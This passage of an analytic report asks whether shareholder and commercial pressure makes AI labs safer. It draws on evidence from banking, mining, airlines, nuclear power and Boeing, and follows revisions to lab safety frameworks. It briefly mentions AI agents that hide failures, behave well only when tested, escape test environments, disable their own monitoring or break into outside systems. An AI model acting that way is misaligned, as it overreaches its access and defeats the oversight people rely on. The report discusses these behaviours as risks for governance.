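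A less important qualification here is that companies with limited assets may sometimes spend too much on precautions, as Friehe and Tabbach showed in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*. If an accident bankrupts a company, its victims take whatever money it has left, so the owners would have lost the money spent on precautions anyway. But for a $1 trillion company facing a $10 trillion catastrophe, this effect would lead to too much care only if the catastrophe were more than about 90% likely.

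A more serious weakness is that injurers in Shavell's model lose only money. Shareholders and executives who think AI could kill them or their children have a reason for caution even if their liability is capped. We can infer little from their shareholdings about how strongly this motivates them, or whether they believe the danger is real.

### Companies with something to lose

The $3 trillion lab in the example accepts the delay because it has more to lose. Economists who study banks call what a bank has to lose its franchise value, or charter value, which is the present value of the profits it expects to earn if it doesn't fail. A bank with a high franchise value should take fewer risks. Competition reduces those expected profits and so makes risk more attractive.

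*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models banks that each choose between a prudent investment and a gamble with a lower expected return. If the gamble succeeds, the bank keeps the profit. If it fails, depositors or their insurer bear much of the loss, but the bank loses its licence. The bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit it expects from gambling is smaller than the chance of failure times its franchise value, which is the value of the future profits it would earn by keeping its licence.

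Suppose gambling would earn a bank an extra $10 million this year but carry a one-in-five chance of failure. If the bank's franchise is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so the bank stays prudent. If competition reduces the franchise's value to $40 million, the expected loss is only $8 million, so the bank gambles. A gambling bank can also afford to offer savers a higher interest rate, which draws deposits away from prudent rivals. Hellmann and colleagues call this the market-stealing effect, and it is banking's version of the race to the bottom.

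The history of American banking gives the theory some support. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether stronger competition had lowered the value of bank charters and led banks to take more risk. The 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, falling charter values and the bank failures of the 1980s. The relationship may not be stable, though. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that charter value restrained risk-taking less in later years, even though charters had become more valuable. They thought stricter capital rules and closer scrutiny by investors might have partly replaced charter value as a restraint on risk.

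Most of Anthropic's enormous valuation depends on future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. A bank in that position would protect its future profits by being prudent, but an AI lab may have to move fast to protect its own. A lab worth $3 trillion because investors expect it to reach AGI first could lose much of that value if a rival got there first.

The worked example assumed that a delay costs $20 billion regardless of the company's size, while the last column below assumes that it costs 2% of the company's value.

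| Value of the lab | Shareholders' expected gain from the delay | Decision if it costs $20 billion | Decision if it costs 2% of the lab's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | Refuse | Refuse (cost: $20 billion) |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | Indifferent | Refuse (cost: $40 billion) |
| $3 trillion | $30 billion | Accept | Refuse (cost: $60 billion) |

When the cost of delay grows in proportion to the company's value, shareholders in a larger company are no more willing to accept it. They accept a delay only if the percentage of the company's value it costs is smaller than the number of percentage points by which it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Franchise value therefore gives shareholders a much more reliable reason to support cheap precautions, such as better security, than to let a rival go first.

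In the banking model, a regulator also closes any bank whose gamble fails. A lab whose gamble fails would lose its franchise only if customers, courts or governments punished it as severely. A lab that has already fallen behind has little franchise left to protect. Hellmann and colleagues mention banks "gambling on resurrection", which take large risks because success might save them and they have little left to lose. A lab with huge bills for computing power and disappointing sales could be in the same position.

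Hellmann and colleagues proposed limiting the interest banks could pay savers, in combination with capital requirements. The ceiling limits competition and so protects franchise value. A joint agreement to pace AI development could work in a similar way, making the labs safer and more profitable. The higher profits are one reason to take the antitrust objections seriously.

### Shareholders who own everything else

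Many shareholders in an AI lab also own shares in other companies. A pension fund or index fund may hold shares in hundreds of companies, and a catastrophe would damage most of them. Such an investor has a financial reason to care about harm that the lab itself would never pay for.

Suppose a fund owns 2% of the $1 trillion lab and 2% of every other listed company. The $20 billion delay costs the fund $400 million. If the catastrophe would destroy $4 trillion of stock-market value, including the lab, the delay also saves the fund 2% of 1% of $4 trillion, or $800 million. The fund should support the delay. An investor who owned the same 2% of the lab and nothing else would save only $200 million and should oppose it.

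Diversified ownership could also weaken the race between labs. GeekWire noted that Amazon and Microsoft each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one lab pauses and its customers move to the other, an investor in both loses less than an investor in only the lab that paused. But Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so a slowdown at both labs would reduce their sales.

Diversified investors might also oppose a delay because of their stakes in other companies. If AI is about to raise profits across the economy, delaying a new model means lost profits at every company that would have used it. The fund in the example would oppose the delay if it cost other listed companies more than $20 billion in profits. An investor who considers only the value of a portfolio also leaves out deaths and the losses of people who own no shares.

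Even a fund that wants caution may achieve little. At Anthropic, it cannot outvote the founders. It would also have to pay for its own research into whether a model was dangerous, while every other shareholder would benefit without paying. Diversification gives investors a reason to support safety rules that bind all the labs, but a much weaker reason to oppose a single release by one company.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

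In November 2023, when investors and staff had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI, its board tried to remove the chief executive. The board belonged to a non-profit and had no duty to maximize anyone's return. Tasha McCauley, a board member, later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Several directors had come to distrust Altman. Helen Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior", according to Newsday. The board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Another dispute bore more directly on safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, recounts that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned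 it had approved only one. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

On Friday, 17 November, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company hours later. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

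The firing also interrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the sale would have let staff cash out shares they could not otherwise trade. Staff therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, though many may also have been loyal to him or angry that the board had explained so little.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that taking over the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares employees had been promised. On Sunday night, after the board appointed Emmett Shear interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and other key people. Microsoft's share price rose when the market opened on Monday, according to Fortune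 (2023).

Fortune also reported that hundreds of employees signed a letter that Monday asking the board to resign. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave much more believable, since they could do similar work there and perhaps lose little money. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with few employees. Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft wanted a larger role in how OpenAI was run (Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

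On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire reported that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft's president thought the economist Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, who regretted the firing, had voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

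Nadella denies that he demanded Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Altman had started the discussion of directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The directors probably had the legal right to ignore them, but they had little practical choice once their staff had somewhere else to go, and Microsoft's offer had helped to put them in that position.

It is less clear that Altman's reinstatement put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board fired Altman because of a "breakdown in trust", not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has released only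 a summary of the findings, and its new directors got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back.

Even if the summary is accurate, trust and safety are hard to separate, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether a model has passed its tests. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever testified that he had worried Altman's behaviour was bad for the safe development of AI. Still, the board asked staff and investors to accept the loss of a popular leader with very little explanation. It never asked them to choose between preventing a dangerous product and protecting their money. A better-prepared board with a clear safety case might have kept more of them on its side.

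Microsoft and the other investors did not take over OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, thezvi observed that they had no seat on it, and that the latest directors had no known close ties to Altman but also no known background in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors' lack of safety experience had concerned her. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

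## What stock-market listing did to safety in other industries

OpenAI's boardroom crisis was one event at a private company, so it reveals little about public shareholders. Coal mines, factories, airlines and power stations offer more evidence, because thousands of them have changed owners while regulators counted their accidents. These industries differ from AI, and most of the data concern injuries to workers rather than harm to the public, but they show what managers tend to do when safety costs money and owners want more profit.

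Simple comparisons of listed and private companies can mislead. Listed coal companies, for example, have more deaths per mine, but their mines are much bigger. Researchers therefore look for events that change a company's ownership and little else.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examined the effect of listing on innovation, not safety. It compared companies that listed with companies that filed for a listing and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the Nasdaq index falls soon after they file, which has nothing to do with the quality of their engineers. Bernstein used these swings in the index to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups. The average quality of a newly listed company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in five years, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate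 School of Business (2013). Companies that stayed private showed no such decline. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive, though the companies also hired new people and bought innovations from outside.

Alignment research resembles the work that suffered after companies went public, because it is exploratory and may not pay off for years. But patent citations don't measure safety. Bernstein's findings also apply most directly to companies whose listing depended on market conditions, and a lab that investors are very eager to own may behave differently.

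### Mines and factories

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) is the most worrying study of listing and safety. It covers 4,257 US coal mines belonging to 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed at some point. It compares the same mine before and after a move between private and listed ownership, either because its owner's status changed or because another company bought it. Differences in geology and mining method between mines therefore can't explain the results. The mines' safety records did not change significantly in the years just before the switch.

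Federal inspectors grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Under listed owners, violations in the category least likely to cause an accident rose by 57%. More dangerous violations didn't rise significantly, and neither did the total after the researchers adjusted for each mine's size and output. Deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, or about one extra death per mine every ten years, compared with an average of one death per mine every 45 years across the sample. Coal production per hour of work rose by 13.2%, and the extra violations came mainly from the mines whose productivity had grown most.

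Managers of listed mines thus seem to have increased output by taking risks that rarely lead to an accident. They did so only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders can't tell whether a bad year was caused by low prices or poor management, so managers try hard to keep profits up. When the inspectors' office moved much farther from a mine, violations and output both rose if the mine's owner was listed, but not if it was private.

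The researchers also estimated whether the extra risk was profitable. A fatal accident reduced a listed owner's stock-market value by $31.57 million on average. Multiplying that loss by 0.097 deaths gives an expected cost of $3.06 million per mine per year, slightly less than the $3.19 million the extra coal was worth. The calculation is rough because it treats all the revenue from the extra coal as profit, and it counts only shareholders' losses from a miner's death.

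The study's main weakness is that no outside event, such as the market swings Bernstein used, determined which mines changed hands. Any new owner, listed or not, might disrupt a mine's routines. Deaths are also so rare that a few accidents can change the estimate considerably.

Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found the opposite in a much wider range of industries. They used injury records that workplaces had reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Private companies averaged 9.1 injuries a year for roughly every 100 full-time workers, and listed companies averaged 8.4. The paper's online appendix reports larger adjusted gaps, based on up to 193,948 annual records. After adjusting for industry, state and workplace size, the researchers found that listed companies had 1.35 fewer injuries. When they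 compared the same workplace under listed and private ownership, the gap was 1.83, or about a fifth of the private rate.

They attribute the difference to scrutiny. The press wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Inspectors also made more unscheduled visits to listed companies and fined them more heavily. In an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang said that reporters and regulators have limited time and sensibly spend it on the most visible companies.

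The result had the same direction in several tests, but its size varied. One correction for companies choosing whether to list produced a gap of 5.7 injuries, which is hard to believe because it is more than half the rate at private companies. The data also cover only the injuries that employers reported.

The two studies may be compatible, because they measure different dangers. The coal study found no significant difference in injuries, but it did find one in deaths and in the violations least likely to cause an accident. Ordinary injuries happen every week, and inspectors and reporters notice them, so a listed company might work to prevent those while accepting more of the risks that outsiders can't see.

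Private equity buyouts complicate that explanation. In a buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and a listed company's shares leave the stock market. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tracked injuries at individual US workplaces and found a large and lasting decline after buyouts of listed companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* put the decline at 11% to 15%. OSHA also found fewer violations. The decline in injuries conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding that the same kind of ordinary injuries are less common at listed companies.

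Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw reported in a 2018 draft that there was no such decline in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, and they linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. But the buyout of a listed company also replaces thousands of scattered shareholders with one attentive owner, and a company that was already private probably had such an owner before. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of less market pressure from the effect of a more attentive owner. Buyout firms may also pick companies whose operations are easiest to improve. Companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market later, so buyout firms may have treated safety as part of preparing a company for sale.

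Anthropic now has public shareholders, but its founders kept a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. It has so far avoided much of the problem if listing harms safety by scattering ownership, but not if the harm comes from having a share price that everyone watches.

### Targets and thin profits

A company's share price can fall sharply if its earnings miss stock-market analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared injuries at companies that met or barely beat these forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample had 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 companies. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or barely beat the forecast, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS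 Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gave the raw annual injury rates as one worker in 24 in those periods and about one in 27 otherwise.

A company that only just meets its earnings forecast has often had to make an extra effort to do so. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries at these companies rose along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training. General financial weakness can't easily explain the pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. The study doesn't prove that pressure to meet forecasts caused the injuries, since a sudden rush of orders, for instance, might both overwork the staff and raise earnings to the forecast.

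Airlines show a similar pattern. According to Brigham Young University, a study by its researcher Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which the airline's financial performance missed or exceeded the target. Madsen didn't think managers consciously traded safety for profit.

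Analysts can also help improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts may choose to follow better-run companies, so this too is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that being watched is less dangerous than having a target slightly out of reach. Private companies have such targets too. For example, Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI reportedly depended on OpenAI meeting its revenue goal for 2022.

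A shortage of money can make a company less safe even when it has no financial target to meet. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that the cost of a crash couldn't distort the results. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures at the accident rate of the early 1980s. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own past, which makes it unlikely that the link arose only because well-managed airlines were both more profitable and safer.

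The link was clearest at small airlines and disappeared at the largest. Rose suggested that large airlines might have easier access to money, or that regulators might watch them more closely. Accidents were too rare to settle the question, and Rose had no data on what the airlines spent on safety. The result still somewhat supports Amodei's argument that a richer Anthropic can better afford caution. But the top labs resemble large airlines more than small ones, and their spending commitments could leave even a rich lab short of cash.

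### Power stations that earn nothing while shut

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the nuclear reactors in the United States to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and many people feared they would neglect maintenance.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities had kept. Safety was no worse at the sold reactors and possibly better. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity.

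Hausman thinks the new owners were careful because shutdowns had become so expensive. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so at market prices each day of operation brought in a large profit, which the owner lost when the reactor was offline. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. The new owners therefore had a financial reason to improve safety, at least by preventing the kinds of faults that stop a reactor.

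Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller benefit, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their results weaken the claim that the sales improved safety, but they aren't evidence that the sales made it worse.

Nobody can tell from these records whether a meltdown became more or less likely. Hausman assumed that small faults and disasters rise and fall together, but admitted that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly. The incentive depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and it weakens when a plant is about to close anyway. Since many of the utilities had shareholders too, the study is more about exposure to market prices than listing.

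### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the industrial case most like a race between AI labs. Two of the airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the plane for 18 months and published their report in September 2020.

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with much more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new design, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011, American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus, and within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the old 737 instead. The House transportation committee found that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production.

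The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' input. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing the MCAS software as a new function could lead to closer examination and more training. Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots didn't know the software existed.

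The committee also found warnings that Boeing had failed to act on properly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2017, it learned that an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet, and it planned to fix this in 2020. In 2018, a senior manager at the factory asked his superiors to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they didn't pause it.

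Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure. An AI lab's staff could face similar pressure if they certified the lab's own models.

After the first MAX crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, led regulators around the world to ground it.

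We can't tell from this case what a stock-market listing does to safety. Boeing built many very safe aircraft during its decades on the stock market, Airbus also has public shareholders, and no private company built a similar aircraft for comparison. The committee also started from a disaster, and schedule pressure surely affects many projects that end well. Its findings are better evidence about the effects of competition, because it traced several of the decisions to the rival aircraft and to promises Boeing had made to win orders.

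Boeing's shareholders didn't gain from the shortcuts, because the grounding cost the company about $20 billion, many times what it would have owed Southwest for simulator training. The threat of such a loss would have deterred managers who saw the danger clearly. But Boeing's managers had schedules and sales promises to meet every month, while the danger depended on a sensor failure that might be years away.

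### When profit protects safety

Pressure from owners seems to improve safety when accidents are frequent, visible, traceable to the company and expensive for it. Reactor faults meet all or nearly all of these conditions. The safety violations that increased at coal mines under listed owners rarely caused accidents, and shareholders were unlikely to notice them before somebody died.

Frequent accidents let shareholders learn what a shortcut costs. Suppose a manager's shortcut saves a company $10 million a year but creates a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $4 billion accident. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so informed shareholders would object. But there is about a 97.5% chance that no accident happens in five years, in which case the manager has added $50 million to profits and looks very competent. If the accident instead cost $20 million and happened about once a year, shareholders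 would notice the problem almost immediately.

How visible a company's safety record is depends partly on law. Gilje and Wittry cite research on a rule that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved at those mines and productivity fell, even though the inspectors' records already existed. Investors or managers apparently gave the records more attention once they appeared in documents they had to read.

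The harms that people fear from AI meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Frequent? | Visible? | Traceable to the company? | Costly to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that stops a reactor | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden flaw in an airliner | No | Usually only after a crash | Yes, after an investigation | Yes |
| Misuse of an AI model | Attempts are; great harm is rare | Partly | Often not | Seldom |
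| Misaligned AI agent working for a customer | Small failures are | Yes, unless the agent hides them | Usually | Yes, through lost customers |
| Single irreversible AI catastrophe | No | Too late | Perhaps never | Only up to the company's value |

Commercial pressure is a weak protection against misuse. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to reveal which one, and may have used several. The victims usually aren't the lab's customers, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, while customers whom a safeguard wrongly blocks can. A scandal would still hurt a listed lab, and public attention may make it more careful about the kinds of misuse that reporters can easily demonstrate.

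Misaligned agents give investors a better reason to care about safety. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and can usually trace the loss, and a lab whose agents do this often will lose sales. A listing could plausibly help with such failures, as it seems to have helped with ordinary injuries at the companies Liang studied. It helps much less if the agent conceals what it did or behaves well only when it detects a test. Agents can also harm outsiders, who have no contract to cancel, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

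Investor pressure can't be relied on to prevent a single irreversible catastrophe, because labs would have no series of such accidents to learn from and a share price can't fall far enough to reflect the harm. Even in Boeing's case, regulators and investors could respond after a second 737 MAX crash, and the plane could be grounded.

The best substitute is to count the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators count unplanned shutdowns because they can't wait for meltdowns to judge whether a plant is safe. For AI, these failures might include agents that escape a test environment or disable their own monitoring. Counting them would show owners part of the danger often enough for them to care about it. This would work only if small failures rise and fall with the risk of a large one, which Hausman had to assume even for reactors. That assumption is more doubtful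 for AI, because a lab can train a model until the warning signs disappear without removing their cause.

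## What became of the companies' written safety commitments

The AI labs have written their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and set out what the company must do before it trains or releases a model that has them. Deciding in advance should leave managers less room to argue when a launch is at stake. But each company can rewrite its own framework, and the biggest labs have all done so as their models came closer to having these capabilities.

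### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. The policy left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

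The next few versions loosened the details but kept the promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company moved full testing from every three months to every six, with earlier tests if a model grew much more powerful. In March 2025, it dropped a plan to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

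Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect that same month, so it relaxed the requirement just as it became binding. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The argument is sensible, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made the change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

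Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the more ambitious list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models came out before the studies ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that the requirements at the higher levels might be impossible to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that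 described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

In other statements, the company put more weight on competition. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

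### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the old policy worked well when its targets were difficult but achievable, just as he runs five kilometres faster when chasing a personal record than the world record. The policy pushed Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and it made many departments cooperate to keep them running. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels that required protection from state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw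 no way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

He says that declaring a model had crossed the next threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects its reports to be more honest now that a bad result would do the company less damage.

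He is probably right about that, and his account is also an insider's testimony that commercial stakes influence safety judgments. But Anthropic could have addressed the problem without removing the penalty, by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also thought a lone pause would achieve little. He expected some rivals to treat it as an opportunity, and he thought the public might see it as a false alarm because the evidence was so ambiguous. He noted that METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for companies whose rivals raced ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe". Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching that point. Karnofsky doubted that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, and he thought changing the policy at the last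 moment would have sent a worse signal to other labs.

Many readers were unconvinced. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A third objection was that if a company can change a commitment whenever it likes, it has not committed to anything. If that is right, Anthropic gave up little in February, but for more than two years it had earned trust with a promise much weaker than it sounded.

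### What Anthropic promised instead

The new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
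- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments promises a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. The first commitment works much like the leader's caution in the 2013 race model.

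The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. If the company believes a model poses a significant risk, it must say so even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap for security and alignment, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report, but only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The rewrite kept an older rule that a third party must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

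Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. An April version let the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review. The July version guaranteed access to the complete Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold for automated AI research if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic is still adjusting this definition, which triggers its strictest promises, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That difficulty supports Karnofsky's complaint about fixed rules.

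### OpenAI's clause about rivals and its computing pledge

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. The version in force in June 2026 dated from April 2025. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, this version requires safeguards against misuse and theft for models with "High" capability. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI has to stop development until it has suitable safeguards. The framework is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

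The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the rival's model, so lowering its own figure to 80% adds almost no risk. This argument assumes criminals know which model is weaker and have access to it. The conditions prevent two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, because each must stay safer than the other, but they let a company with no such clause lower the standard for everyone else.

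In July 2023, OpenAI also made a promise that should have been easier to check. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team in reporting that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

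OpenAI published no schedule or accounts for the pledge, so outsiders couldn't measure how far the company fell short. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. A promise of a fixed share of each year's computing power would have kept pace with the company's growth, but would have required much more computing power.

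### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. According to one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, later versions have effectively voided the pause commitments.

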